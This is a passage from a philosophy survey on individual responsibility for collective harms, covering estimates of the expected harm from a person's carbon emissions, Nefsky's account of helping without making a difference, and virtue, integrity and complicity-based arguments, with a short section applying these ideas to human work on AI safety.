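lifetime harm = tonnes emitted × warming per tonne × harm per degree.

The warming from each tonne of carbon dioxide is tiny but fairly well known. *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming* (Parncutt 2019) assumes that burning about a trillion tonnes of carbon warms the planet by 2 °C. Burning a tonne of carbon produces 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so each tonne of carbon dioxide adds about 2/(3.67 × 10¹²), or 5.5 × 10⁻¹³ °C. The average American's lifetime emissions of 1,276 tonnes therefore add about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ °C, which is less than a billionth of a degree.

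The harm per degree is much less certain. Some writers estimate the total harm from climate change and divide it among the people or tonnes responsible, which gives the average harm. Others estimate the harm one extra tonne would do. The two methods agree only if harm rises in proportion to emissions. If harm rose with the square of the warming, for example, the last tonne would do twice as much harm as the average tonne.

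### Nolt's estimate

The best-known estimate of the average harm is from John Nolt's *How Harmful Are the Average American's Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* (2011), which concludes that an average American's lifetime emissions cause the serious suffering or death of one or two people. Nye's *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?* gives Nolt's figure for those emissions as 1,840 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a measure that includes other greenhouse gases.

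Nolt took the American's share of the total to be one two-billionth. If emissions cause two billion people to suffer or die over the next thousand years, that share comes to one person, and if they harm four billion, two people. Cullity objects in *Climate harms* (2019) that Nolt assumed without argument that 4% of the world's population would suffer serious harm or death. Nolt's result is proportional to that percentage, so if the true figure were 0.4%, the result would be a tenth as large.

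Nolt's phrase "suffering or death" also covers very different harms, which Cullity's own estimate separates. It starts from reports of 150,000 climate deaths in 2000 and 300,000 in 2010, with about a thousand people seriously affected for every death. Cullity projects 540,000 deaths a year at 1.8 °C of warming and assumes that rate continues for a thousand years. One two-billionth of the resulting 540 million deaths is about a quarter of a death, and the same share of the other harms is about 290 cases of people losing their livelihood or needing emergency help. Much of this total comes from centuries about which nobody has good evidence.

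Kawall (2011), in *Future Harms and Current Offspring*, raises a different objection to Nolt's arithmetic. He argues that being responsible for a two-billionth of the suffering of two billion people is less bad than being responsible for all of one person's suffering. Glover would presumably have disagreed, since he thought his bandits did as much harm by taking beans as by taking bowls. The objection is also weaker if the American's emissions have a small chance of killing someone outright, because that harm isn't divided into tiny shares among many people.

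Parncutt also uses an average, but counts only deaths. Parncutt estimates that a trillion tonnes of carbon would cause roughly a billion premature deaths, or one for every 1,000 tonnes. That is one death per 3,670 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so an average American's lifetime emissions would cause 0.35 deaths. Parncutt thinks the true total could be about three times higher or lower.

### Bressler's mortality cost of carbon

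Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, instead estimated the effect of one extra tonne. He added deaths from heat and cold to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate, and compared the number of deaths with and without a small increase in emissions in 2020. In a scenario where the world warms by 4.1 °C by 2100, each extra tonne causes 2.26 × 10⁻⁴ deaths by then, or one death per 4,434 tonnes. At 1,276 tonnes per American lifetime, that is one death per 3.5 lifetimes, or 0.29 deaths per lifetime.

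Nolt's estimate is 3.5 to 7 times as large as Bressler's. A factor of 1.4 comes from lifetime emissions, since Nolt assumes an American emits 1,840 tonnes and Bressler assumes 1,276. The rest comes from the harm per tonne. Nolt's figures imply one victim for every 920 to 1,840 tonnes, which is 2.4 to 4.8 times Bressler's rate. But the two estimates don't measure the same thing, because Nolt also counts people who suffer without dying and looks a thousand years ahead.

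Bressler's result depends heavily on how much the world warms. If governments held warming to 2.4 °C, an American's lifetime emissions would cause about 0.14 deaths instead of 0.29. His estimates for the hotter scenario range from about −0.22 to 0.87 deaths, and a negative number would mean that the extra emissions prevent more temperature-related deaths than they cause. Bressler leaves out deaths from flooding, infectious disease, war and food shortages, and including them would probably raise the total.

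The 0.29 also looks high compared with Bressler's own curve for total deaths. He projects about 100,000 extra deaths a year up to 2 °C of warming and over four million at 4 °C. Each degree in between therefore adds about two million deaths a year. His baseline scenario takes about 50 years to go from 2 °C to 4 °C. An extra degree throughout that time would cause about 100 million deaths, so the warming from an American's lifetime emissions, 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ °C, would cause 0.07.

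This calculation is crude, and DICE may produce more warming per tonne than Parncutt's round figure implies. Bressler notes that other researchers have faulted the climate part of DICE. Baldassare and colleagues used a different climate model, and their results are compatible with either number. Still, 0.29 may be several times too high for deaths from heat and cold alone.

John Broome, who defended the expected-harm view against Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong, measures this harm in years of life lost rather than deaths. In a paper summarised in his *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, he very tentatively estimates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world does little about climate change, or by about half a year if the response is moderately strong.

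### Does a single drive change the weather?

In *Against Denialism*, Broome argues that an individual's emissions may do actual harm and certainly do expected harm. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a very small disturbance can eventually change the weather completely. Broome therefore thinks that going for a drive on Sunday will make the world's weather entirely different a few decades later. Typhoons will form at other times and places, and different people will catch cholera. The drive will cause some deaths and prevent others.

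*Against Broome's "Against Denialism"* (Bakshi 2023) quotes Broome as holding that a drive is about as likely to do good as harm. If the drive could equally well cause a typhoon or prevent one, its possible effects may seem to cancel out, leaving no reason to expect harm.

Driving and staying at home each lead to an unpredictable sequence of weather. Nobody can tell which will be worse, so most of the possible differences cancel in expectation. But the drive also leaves the planet very slightly warmer, and a warmer planet has more dangerous weather on average. Nye reports a similar reply from Christopher Morgan-Knapp and Charles Goodman, who argue that emissions make harmful chains of events more likely without making beneficial ones more likely.

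Chaos explains how a drive could have large effects, but the expected harm comes from the warming, so Broome's case depends less on the physics of chaos than it first appears. Cullity notes that some experts think tiny disturbances only occasionally grow into storms. If they are right, most drives may harm nobody, but the expected harm stays the same.

Bakshi objects that Broome's argument also condemns staying at home, because anything you do will change the weather. But staying at home adds less warming, so it has less expected harm. Bakshi also thinks Broome would have to tell people to skip a breath whenever they could. The usual answer is that the carbon we breathe out came from plants that had recently taken it from the air, so breathing adds almost no warming. Bakshi says Broome can't give this answer because he cares only about expected harm. But Broome can give it, because if breathing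 adds almost no warming, it has almost no expected harm.

Bakshi makes a better point about offsetting, which means paying to remove or prevent as much carbon dioxide as you emit. Broome has written that a person who does this has no overall effect on the climate. But by Broome's own argument, the drive and the offset both change the weather, and some people may die who would otherwise have lived. Offsetting can cancel the expected harm of a drive, but it doesn't guarantee that nobody is harmed.

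Bakshi also objects to Broome's use of the social cost of carbon to measure a drive's expected harm. One of the models behind these estimates adds a billion tonnes of carbon to a single year's emissions, calculates the extra damage, and divides by a billion. Bakshi argues that this begs the question against people who think that only large amounts do harm. The same problem arose in estimating the effect of one chicken purchase from the effect of a million. Whether dividing gives the right answer depends on the shape of the harm function, which relates total emissions to harm.

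### The shape of the climate harm function

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2013 report, which Cullity cites, found that long-term warming is approximately proportional to total carbon dioxide emissions. A tonne therefore adds about as much warming whether the world has already emitted one trillion tonnes or two. Even small emissions add to warming, whereas a shop manager may ignore small changes in sales.

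On Bressler's figures, harm rises faster than warming. A million extra tonnes emitted in 2020 would cause five deaths in the five years around 2048, when the world is 2 °C above pre-industrial levels, and 40 in the last five years of the century, when it is 4 °C above them. Broome has argued that harm is roughly proportional to cumulative emissions. If Bressler's curve is more accurate, dividing the total harm equally among all tonnes understates the harm an extra tonne does in a hot world.

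Cullity points out that harm can't rise perfectly smoothly with emissions, because a person either dies or doesn't. But it may rise in a great many small steps. Every flood defence has a height at which it fails, and every heatwave kills some people who would have survived a slightly cooler one. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so a tonne has a chance of making a difference on many occasions.

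This makes Kagan's expected-value argument easier to defend for emissions than for meat. If harm rises smoothly with total emissions X, a small addition e does expected harm of about e × E[H′(X)], where E[H′(X)] is the slope of the harm curve H averaged over the possible totals. The driver doesn't have to assume that she is equally likely to be at any distance from a threshold. Even if she knew exactly how much everyone else would emit, the slope would still be above zero.

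With many small steps, the result is nearly the same unless she knows where the steps are. To be in the position of Richard's T-shirt customer, she would need to know how close the world is to every future flood and heatwave, to within a tiny fraction of a billionth of a degree. Bernward Gesang argues that small emissions may be unable to cause such events. Nye replies that Gesang shows at most that the emissions' effects lack precise probabilities, which doesn't mean the probabilities are zero.

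Some steps may be very large. A *tipping point* is a level at which a small change can switch a large part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, into a different state. Bakshi cites a study by Timothy Lenton and colleagues that lists fifteen parts of the climate system that may have tipping points. Tipping points are triggering cases like Kagan's lake, but on a much larger scale.

Suppose a tipping point lies between 2 °C and 3 °C, with every temperature in that range equally likely, and that crossing it would cause 100 million deaths. If warming is going to peak within that range, an American's lifetime emissions have about a 7 in 10 billion chance of triggering it. This adds 0.07 expected deaths, as much as the rough estimate for heat and cold. These figures are invented, but they show that tipping points can add to the expected harm of a tonne of emissions even though that tonne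 will almost certainly not trigger one.

Knowledge can weaken this argument, as it did with the butcher. If we knew that the world had already crossed the tipping point, or would stay well below it, an extra tonne would have practically no chance of triggering it. But the tonne would still do harm in other ways. Baldassare and colleagues worry that talk of a 1.5 °C limit makes small cuts seem pointless once the world has passed it. Those cuts would be pointless only if all the harm came from crossing that limit. It is much less clear that the risk of AI catastrophe responds smoothly to small changes in effort.

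### One drive and one flight

Avram Hiller calculated the expected harm of a 40-kilometre Sunday drive, which emits about 14.1 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent. He took the lower end of Nolt's estimate to mean one lost life per 1,840 tonnes. The drive emits about 1/130,000 of that amount, so its expected harm equals that of a 1 in 130,000 chance of killing someone. If a life lasts 80 years, the expected loss is 5.4 hours of life, which Hiller compared to ruining someone's afternoon.

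 The other estimates give lower figures for the same drive:

| Basis | Average American's lifetime emissions | One 40 km drive |
|---|---|---|
| Nolt's lower figure, counted as a death | 1 death | 1 in 130,000 chance of a death |
| Bressler, 4.1 °C scenario | 0.29 deaths | 1 in 314,000 chance of a death |
| Bressler's curve with Parncutt's warming per tonne | 0.07 deaths | 1 in 1.3 million chance of a death |
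| Broome, weak response to climate change | 6 to 7 years of life | about 38 minutes of life |
| Broome, moderately strong response | half a year of life | about 3 minutes of life |

The figures for Broome assume that his average American also emits 1,276 tonnes. The drive does about $1.40 of damage based on the Scripps researchers' figure, and about $28 based on Burke's figure for a tonne emitted in 1990.

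Nye thinks that 5.4 hours of someone's life clearly outweighs the fun of a joyride, but not the need to rush someone to hospital. If the true figure is three minutes, the comparison is much closer, and a driver who greatly enjoys her afternoon might do more good than harm. A flight is harder to justify, because a return trip across a continent can emit a tonne, about 70 times as much as the drive. By Broome's estimates, that shortens other people's lives by between 3 and 45 hours in total.

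## Nefsky's account of helping without making a difference

The expected-value argument works only if an act has some chance of changing the outcome. Nefsky thinks people can have an instrumental reason to act even without such a chance. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she argues that an act can do something useful towards an outcome without making a difference to it. On her view, someone who adds a pint to the cart in Drops of Water may be helping to relieve the men's thirst, even if the men would feel just the same without that pint.

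Nefsky thinks many voters already see their votes this way. Before the 2016 American presidential election, she suggested that people who voted for Hillary Clinton would do so because they saw each vote as small but real progress towards electing her. They wouldn't expect one ballot to decide the result. If pressed, they might talk about civic duty instead, but Nefsky thinks their first thought was right.

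### When an act could help

Nefsky holds that not every causal contribution helps. Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* recounts Nefsky's example of a driver whose parking meter already has enough money to last until six o'clock. She knows that parking is free after six, but she adds more money anyway. The police see time on the meter past six, so they don't give her a ticket. Her extra coins are part of the reason they don't, but the coins are superfluous, because she was never going to get a ticket for paying too little.

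Nefsky gives roughly this condition for when an act could help. Suppose that doing X could be part of what causes an outcome Y. Then doing X could help to bring about Y if and only if, when you act, Y might still fail to happen at least partly because there is too little X-ing.

So the outcome has to be open, but that isn't enough. The driver might still get a ticket for parking over the line, which more coins wouldn't prevent. An act that could help may also fail to help. If you pour in your pint and hardly anyone else does, the men go on suffering and you haven't helped to relieve them.

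In Drops of Water, the men may get relief, or they may go on suffering because too few people pour. Your pint could be part of what relieves them, so pouring it could help. In Certain Water, an infallible machine will fill the cart, so a shortage of pints can't leave the men thirsty. They would still drink your pint, but it would be superfluous, like the coins in the meter. A single pint seems to make no difference to anyone's thirst in either case. The verdicts differ only because in Drops of Water the rescue could fail for lack of pints.

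If the machine were only 99% reliable, pouring could help again, though surely there would be less reason to do it than if there were no machine. Nefsky therefore also needs to explain how strong the reason is. According to *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* (Nye, Youngman and Williams, 2024), she is sympathetic to the idea that this strength depends on how important the outcome is, how large a causal contribution the act makes, and how close the chances of success are to 50–50.

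They illustrate the appeal of Nefsky's account with an American presidential election in which the better candidate has a 50% chance of winning. An average voter has about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result. But if the candidate wins, everyone who voted for her helped, so each of her voters has a 50% chance of helping to elect her.

### Could one drop matter after all?

Nefsky thinks that in a case like Drops of Water, a single pint has no chance of changing how anyone feels. Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson (2021), in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, argue that single drops must sometimes matter.

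Suppose that it takes at least 100 drops to affect a person's suffering, and that Dee and Ed are both thirsty. If Dee gets 100 more drops and Ed loses 99, Dee suffers less and Ed suffers no more than before, so total suffering falls. If Ed then gets 100 drops and Dee loses 99, the total falls again. Each of them now has just one extra drop. But if it takes 100 drops to affect anyone, one extra drop each can't have reduced their suffering. The same contradiction arises for any minimum larger than one drop.

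Like Hedden's argument about the torture machine, this one leaves open which drops matter, so a particular pint may still make no difference. But if either argument is right, the expected-value argument applies to Drops of Water, and we may not need a special kind of reason to explain why someone should contribute. Nefsky's account would still be useful where the chance of making a difference is too small to give someone much reason to contribute.

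### A duty to do enough

Having a reason to help does not by itself make helping a duty. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* (2021), Nefsky argues that people have an *imperfect* duty to limit their emissions, which means they must avoid high-emission choices enough of the time, but not every time they could. She reaches this view by posing a dilemma for anyone who judges each act by its expected effects.

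Ms. Lavish heats an indoor swimming pool, takes frequent holidays, and drives her SUV along a scenic highway most Sundays for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment, doesn't use air conditioning, and gets around mostly on foot, by bike or on public transport. Occasionally she drives her grandmother's old Toyota to the woods to hike, and two years ago she flew to Italy with a friend.

If one of Lavish's Sunday drives and one of Green's trips to the woods produce the same emissions and the same pleasure, they have the same expected value. Then either the expected harm is too small to outweigh the pleasure, and Lavish does nothing wrong on any Sunday, or it is large enough, and Green acts wrongly every time she drives to the woods. Nefsky finds both results implausible. The rarity of Green's outings doesn't mean she enjoys them more, since Lavish may love her weekly ritual just as much. Nefsky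 also doesn't think Green should need an exceptionally good day out to justify the drive.

If the duty is to keep one's emissions low enough over time, Lavish violates it and Green doesn't. Nefsky agrees with Sinnott-Armstrong that a particular Sunday drive need not be wrong, but denies that this frees individuals from a duty to cut their emissions. In her view, the duty exists because each low-emission choice makes progress towards less harmful climate change, and it allows some latitude because so little depends on any one choice. She leaves open how low a person's emissions must be.

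Nefsky takes the same view of fair-trade coffee and donations to large relief agencies. An agency plans its food shipments from a large budget, so an extra $30 is unlikely to change what it sends. Someone who already gives away much of her income therefore doesn't act wrongly by buying cinema tickets.

The dilemma depends on the intuition that Green's drive is innocent. Nefsky says that if the drive had a fairly high chance of doing substantial harm, forbidding it would not be too demanding, but she thinks the real chance is tiny. Defenders of expected value can reply, as Norcross did about meat, that people confuse a very small chance with no chance.

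Nye and colleagues can also accept an imperfect duty. They suggest that whether an act is wrong may depend on whether blame or guilt would be appropriate, as well as on whether there is most reason not to do it, and nobody wants to blame Green. They note that Nefsky's 2017 paper also distinguishes what a person has most moral reason to do from what morality requires of her.

### Fanciullo's machines

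Fanciullo doubts that the possibility of helping gives anyone a reason to act. In his case One Mechanism, you have a pint of water and there are no other donors, but a machine will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or none. You are as confident that the machine will work as you would be, in Drops of Water, that enough people will pour. Adding your pint seems pointless. If the machine works, nobody will notice your pint, and if it doesn't, one pint among 10,000 men is useless. But the men might go on suffering for lack of water, so by Nefsky's condition your pint seems able to help.

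Nefsky could reply that her condition is about a lack of acts, and machines don't act. Fanciullo then replaces the single machine with 9,999 separate ones, each as likely to release a pint as the corresponding person in Drops of Water is to pour one. It would be odd if you could help alongside 9,999 people but not alongside 9,999 equally reliable machines. In another version, everyone on earth except you is in the desert and will die without enough water. If machines don't count, you would have no reason of Nefsky's kind to add your share even in this case.

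Fanciullo's last case, Slips on Water, again involves people, but they don't care about the men and don't intend to give up their pints. The floor is very slippery, so when each goes to announce that he won't contribute, there is a good chance that he will fall and spill his water into the cart. These are acts of adding water, though accidental ones, so Nefsky's condition gives you as much reason to pour as in Drops of Water. Fanciullo thinks you have less reason, because he suspects that it depends on whether the others are willing to contribute if enough people join them. He admits that intuitions may differ and that this objection isn't decisive.

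Nefsky's best reply is probably to count any addition of water, whether or not it is an act. The men need water, and it quenches their thirst equally well whether people pour it, people spill it or machines add it. You could then help both in Slips on Water and alongside the 9,999 machines, which doesn't seem absurd.

One Mechanism is a harder case for Nefsky. In that case, your pint can only be the first or the ten-thousandth, so you can't make a difference unless the first or last drop matters to someone. In the other cases, your pint could come at many points in between, and at some of them a drop may matter. This seems to explain why pouring is more obviously pointless in One Mechanism, but the explanation relies on the chance of making a difference, which Nefsky wanted to avoid.

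### Which acts count as the same kind?

Nefsky objected to the supportive banner because it wouldn't relieve the men even if everyone held one up. She objects similarly to accounts based on participation, some of which give people as much reason to pour in a drop as a pint. Nye and colleagues recount that Asker has raised a version of the same objection against Nefsky's own account.

It is difficult to specify the relevant kind of act. If it is "pouring in a pint", then pouring in nine-tenths of a pint is a different kind of act, and every quantity of water would need its own kind. If it is "pouring in water", adding a single drop counts too. But if all 10,000 people added one drop each, each man would get only one drop. So on Nefsky's account, people also seem to have a reason to do something that wouldn't relieve the men even if everyone did it.

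Nefsky can answer that a larger contribution gives a stronger reason, so there is far more reason to pour in a pint than a drop. Asker grants that this answers much of the objection but thinks it still doesn't meet the standard she sets for her rivals. In the water case the remaining problem seems minor, because it isn't absurd to say that there is a very weak reason to add a drop.

The problem is more serious when contributions don't share a common unit. A political decision might depend on demonstrations, online campaigns and private lobbying, and it isn't obvious which of these are acts of the same kind. Defining the kind very narrowly doesn't help Nefsky. Nye and colleagues point out that if the kind includes only the act you are considering, her condition requires that the outcome might fail for lack of that one act. You could then help only if your act might be pivotal.

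Asker also argues that reasons to help can be as weak as the expected-value reasons that Nefsky finds inadequate. For example, if new laws or technology are likely to determine how many animals suffer on farms, an individual shopper has only a small chance of making a small contribution.

### Choosing between causes

Most of the debate is about whether a person has enough reason to contribute to a cause. Nye and colleagues think it is more important to explain which causes deserve her time. Suppose a good candidate for governor is far ahead and has plenty of volunteers, while several good local candidates are in close races. A governor can do more good, but a new volunteer should join a local campaign because it needs her more. They conclude that the strength of a reason to contribute must be proportional to the contribution's expected benefits.

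They use the philosopher Alex Kaiserman's distinction between two ways to measure how much an act contributes to an outcome. *Dependence* measures are based on whether the act made a difference, or how easily it could have. *Production* measures are based on the act's share in a set of causes that together were enough for the outcome.

The two can conflict. Two people have been poisoned, and you and two other rescuers each have one dart loaded with antidote. Hardy Victim needs one dart to survive and Vulnerable Victim needs two. One of the other rescuers has just fired at Hardy Victim and the other at Vulnerable Victim, and your dart will arrive at the same time as theirs. By a production measure, you would contribute more to saving Hardy Victim, because one dart is all that Hardy Victim needs but only half of what Vulnerable Victim needs. But you should obviously fire at Vulnerable Victim,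 who will otherwise die.

Nefsky can agree about the darts, since Hardy Victim's survival is already settled. Nye and colleagues therefore offer another case, in which both outcomes are still open. You can help organise a union on either the day shift or the night shift.

- The day shift needs three organisers. Three workers will come forward if the state passes a bill to increase childcare benefits, which has a 50% chance, and none will if it doesn't.
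- The night shift needs four organisers. You have a 50% chance of persuading three workers to join you.

On the day shift, your help is useless either way. If the bill passes, the three others are enough without you, and if it fails, you can't organise the shift alone. On the night shift, you have a 50% chance of making the difference. But both shifts have a 50% chance of success if you join, both could fail for lack of organisers, and you would be one of four organisers if either succeeded. The factors Nefsky favours therefore give you no reason to prefer the night shift.

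Nye and colleagues admit that Nefsky hasn't explicitly endorsed the production measure this result depends on. She could also say that helping is only one reason among several, and that your chance of making a difference is a further reason to choose the night shift. That seems right, but then the chance of making a difference determines which shift you should choose.

They recommend that she adopt a dependence measure instead. A voter could still say that she has a 50% chance of helping to elect a president, but how much she helps would be proportional to how easily her vote could have decided the election. Probability is also central to Hindriks's *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, which argues that people are obligated to contribute only if their prospects of helping are good enough and they can raise the probability of the outcome to an appropriate extent. Gunnemyr stays closer to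 Nefsky. He argues that an act can bring an outcome closer to happening, and so give someone a reason to do it, even if the outcome will be the same either way.

### Helping to prevent an AI catastrophe

None of these philosophers applies the idea of helping to AI safety, so these conclusions are inferences from their arguments. Whether an AI catastrophe will happen appears to be an open question, and one could happen partly because too few people worked to prevent it. A researcher or donor could therefore help in Nefsky's sense. Like the voter, she might have a good chance of helping but only a tiny chance of being pivotal.

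But it must also be possible for her work to be part of what prevents a catastrophe. Every pint in the cart reaches the men, whereas a safety paper may never reach anyone who builds AI, or may apply only to a type of system that companies have stopped using. A donor also faces the problem that the organisation she supports might have raised the money elsewhere.

It also matters how we describe the relevant kind of act. Suppose the main danger is that companies will ignore alarming results from safety tests they have already run. There would then be enough tests but too little political pressure. Someone who designs another test could help if the relevant kind of act is "working on AI safety", but not if it is "testing AI systems". The first description is so broad that almost anything with a safety label would count as helping. With a description as narrow as "running this experiment", she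 could help only if she might be pivotal. The most useful description would name whatever is in short supply, but to find it she would need to know a good deal about how a catastrophe might happen.

Nefsky's condition is also a poor guide to when further work becomes redundant. The driver's coins are unnecessary once the meter has enough in it, but nobody knows how much safety research is enough. As long as a shortage of research might contribute to a catastrophe, the hundred-thousandth researcher could help, as could the hundredth. If five teams run the same test and find the same danger, a production measure may give each a fifth of the credit. But to decide whether to set up the fifth team, we need to know what it would add to the other four. It might add something, since repeating a test can expose a mistake.

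The account is weakest when used to compare AI safety with other causes. If humanity had a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe, someone who gave one dollar to a useful safety project could claim nearly a 50% chance of helping to save the world. That is no reason to prefer the project to a malaria charity, even though human extinction would be so bad that a trivial part in preventing it might seem to matter more than anything else she could do. To compare the two, she needs to know how much her dollar lowers the probability of catastrophe, which is much harder to estimate.

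The union organiser's reason to choose the night shift also applies to choosing a job within AI safety. One team may have plenty of good applicants, while another can't finish its work without one more engineer. An applicant could help on either team, but she has more reason to join the second.

Nefsky's imperfect duty suits donations better than careers, because a donor can skip a month and still give enough over the year. Choosing a career is more like voting. Nefsky notes that if the duty is to do one's fair share, it leaves no room to skip in one-off cases like voting, where each person has only one chance to contribute. But it would be implausible to conclude that everyone who could work on AI safety must do so. Someone who spends her career preventing pandemics is surely doing enough, so a duty of this kind could require her to help with some serious problem, but not specifically AI.

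## Virtue, integrity and complicity as grounds for individual responsibility

Nefsky tries to show that adding a pint of water could be useful. Other philosophers accept, at least for the sake of argument, that a single drive or purchase changes nothing. They look for a reason to avoid it in the person's character and commitments, or in her connection to other people's wrongdoing.

### Virtue

Jamieson (2007), in *When Utilitarians Should Be Virtue Theorists*, argues from consequences to the importance of character. Sandberg (2011), in *My Emissions Make No Difference*, quotes his example of a joyride in a '57 Chevy, which won't change the climate, just as staying at home won't stabilise it. Jamieson describes people who reason this way driving their old Chevys to meetings of the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, content with their own lives but gloomy about the world. Everyone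 can reason like this, including governments, and Jamieson thinks the result is a downward spiral in which nobody cooperates.

He therefore advises utilitarians to stop calculating and to develop traits that will keep their emissions low whatever other people do. The traits he suggests include humility towards nature, temperance, mindfulness of distant effects, and cooperativeness. A temperate person doesn't go joyriding, so she doesn't need a separate argument against each joyride.

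But a utilitarian still needs a reason to become temperate, and one more temperate person among billions also seems to make no difference. Jamieson could reply that a lifetime of emissions does expected harm, as Bressler's estimates suggest. But then each drive does a little expected harm too, and the virtue mainly serves to stop people from making excuses. Wündisch (2013) raises a practical objection in *Green Votes not Green Virtues*, arguing that trying to fight climate change by changing people's virtues faces severe obstacles.

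Ronald Sandler has also recommended virtue as a way around the inefficacy problem. Sandberg accepts this approach's claim that people ought to develop green virtues, but rejects its claim that these virtues require them not to drive or fly even when doing so would harm nobody. He argues that a virtuous person cares about practical consequences, and that someone who never flew even though her seat made no difference would seem detached from the real world. But he thinks it shows bad character to use inefficacy as an excuse for giving up on the environment, and that someone who concludes that staying off planes is useless should look for something more useful to do.

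Nefsky raises a similar objection about the Drops of Water case in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*. Giving away a pint is generous if it might help, but if it can't, giving it away is wasteful and keeping it isn't greedy. We therefore can't tell what a virtuous person would do until we know whether the pint could help.

### Integrity

Marion Hourdequin appeals to integrity, understood as a fit between a person's political commitments and her own conduct. If someone campaigns for strict climate laws and then flies to Rome for the weekend, the trip conflicts with her commitments regardless of its effect on the atmosphere.

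Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, discusses a related idea from Kwame Anthony Appiah, who asks why people want an organisation to sell its shares in a company that does wrong, even if the sale will have little or no influence. Appiah suggests that they want to avoid a moral taint, and that this makes sense only as a tension between a person's moral identity and what she chooses to be associated with.

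Reasons of integrity apply only to people who have the relevant commitments. Someone who has never cared about the climate can fly to Rome without compromising her integrity, unless we add that she ought to care.

The campaigner's flight also may not conflict with her commitments. Sinnott-Armstrong thought that people could enjoy their Sunday drives while working to make them illegal. If the flight has no effect on the climate, it doesn't work against what she is campaigning for. The objection to her flight is stronger if she tells other people to stop flying, because she then exempts herself from a sacrifice she asks of them.

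### Intending to take part

Christopher Kutz bases complicity on what people intend. As Nefsky explains Kutz's view, someone takes part in a collective action if she acts with a *participatory intention*, an intention to do her part in a joint project. What the group does is then partly her doing, and she is accountable for the results even if they would have been the same without her. One of Kutz's examples is the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War, where each airman set out to do his part in the destruction, though perhaps no single airman made it any worse.

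In Kutz's sense, you can be accountable without having done wrong. Suppose you and a friend are having a picnic, and while you fetch the drinks, she ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket over it. Kutz thinks you may owe the gardener some response, such as an apology, although you weren't at fault. To show that a torturer or an airman acts wrongly, Kutz needs to add that people shouldn't join a project they can expect to do harm.

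Drivers don't fit this account well, because they have no joint project. Sandberg reports Kutz's suggestion that they still take part in a way of life inconsistent with environmental responsibility. Nefsky suggests extending the account to people who drive less. They could intend to do their part in a joint effort to limit the damage, just as people who pour in their pints could intend to do their part in relieving the men's thirst.

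But Nefsky's objection to the friend who talks of "doing your part" applies to Kutz too. He must first show that the pint helps, which she calls the *superfluity problem*. If he says instead that pouring counts because it expresses support, he faces what she now calls the *disconnect problem*, because people could express support equally well with a banner or a T-shirt.

Nefsky also doubts that Kutz can condemn the torturers. Suppose each gets fifty dollars for turning the dial, and one of them turns it only after realising that this won't make the pain any worse. She probably intends to earn fifty dollars, not to take part in torture. Kutz has a partial answer, because on his view people can join a project without wanting it to succeed. His example is an airman who strongly opposes the bombing but takes part to avoid a dishonourable discharge. If the torturer knows that she is being paid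 to carry out one step of a plan to torture someone, she may be in a similar position. This answer doesn't extend to a driver, who isn't carrying out anyone's plan.

Appeals to fairness face the same two problems. Barrett and Raskoff argue that vegans as a group succeed in reducing animal suffering, and that individuals have a duty to take part in this instead of free riding. In *Participatory Moral Reasons* (2023), Cullity asks more generally when other people's worthwhile joint activity gives us a reason to join in.

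Nefsky replies with an example in which a group is pushing a car uphill. One member, Small, is an adult with the muscles of a two-year-old. His pushing doesn't move the car any faster or make the work easier for the others, so it is hard to see how pushing could be his fair share. If fairness requires only that nobody keeps a pint of water when others have given theirs up, a person could meet that requirement by pouring his on the ground.

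Barrett and Raskoff could answer that vegans are more like a crowd made up entirely of Smalls, who can move the car if most of them push. Nefsky agrees that each member of such a crowd has a reason to push. But she thinks this is because his pushing isn't really superfluous, and that someone still has to explain why it isn't.

### Adding to the same quantity

Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren (2020), in *Participation and Superfluity*, try to avoid the superfluity problem with an account that requires no particular intention. They use Kagan's distinction between the outcome that matters morally, such as the men's suffering, and the *underlying dimension*, the quantity that people's acts add to, such as the water in the cart. According to Nefsky, they hold that a person participates in a group that causes an outcome if

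1. her act adds to an underlying dimension, and
2. that dimension causes the outcome because enough other people add to it too.

On one view, we have a reason to participate in groups that benefit others and a reason not to participate in groups that harm them. Drivers, on this view, participate in causing climate harm simply by adding carbon dioxide to the air.

Nefsky agrees that this avoids the original superfluity problem, since a useless pint still adds water to the cart. But she doubts that merely adding to a quantity gives anyone a moral reason. In collective cases we may unknowingly assume that each addition helps, so she looks for cases where it clearly doesn't.

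In Vending Machine, A, B and C meet two starving hikers near a machine that sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. A can put in $5, B can put in $10, and C has only a quarter. A and B should obviously pay. Their $15 buys three bars, and adding C's quarter would not buy a fourth. The quarter also makes no difference if only one of them pays or if neither does.

C's quarter adds to the money in the machine, so on Wieland and van Oeveren's account C has a moral reason to put it in. Nefsky finds this implausible. She compares C to D, who has no money but asks to hold the granola bars for a moment before the hikers get them. Like C, D would be inserting himself into the rescue without helping, and morality surely doesn't recommend that.

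Locks is a similar case about harm. Austin Powers, who can't swim, is wading in a canal when Dr. Evil and his henchman open the locks to drown him. You jump in to save him, and your body raises the water by an amount too small to make things worse. On Wieland and van Oeveren's account, you participate in the attempt to drown him by adding to the water level. They can say that your reason to rescue him outweighs your reason to stay out. But Nefsky thinks the tiny rise gives you no reason to stay out.

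She argues that even if such reasons exist, they face the disconnect problem. Wieland and van Oeveren originally held that participation doesn't come in degrees, so you could participate just as fully by adding one drop and keeping the rest of your pint. A larger contribution doesn't always make you more of a participant, though they might say it does. If you stretch out over two seats at a concert, you don't participate in it twice as much.

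Their account also gives people as much reason to pour in Certain Water, where a machine will fill the cart anyway, as in Drops of Water. Wieland has since revised the account so that the reason gets stronger the more certain it is that the group will cause the benefit or harm. Nefsky points out that this makes the reason to pour strongest in Certain Water, where nobody needs the pint.

Philosophers are still working out who belongs to a group that does harm. *Participation and Collective Harm* (2024) proposes a new account.

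### Contributing without being pivotal

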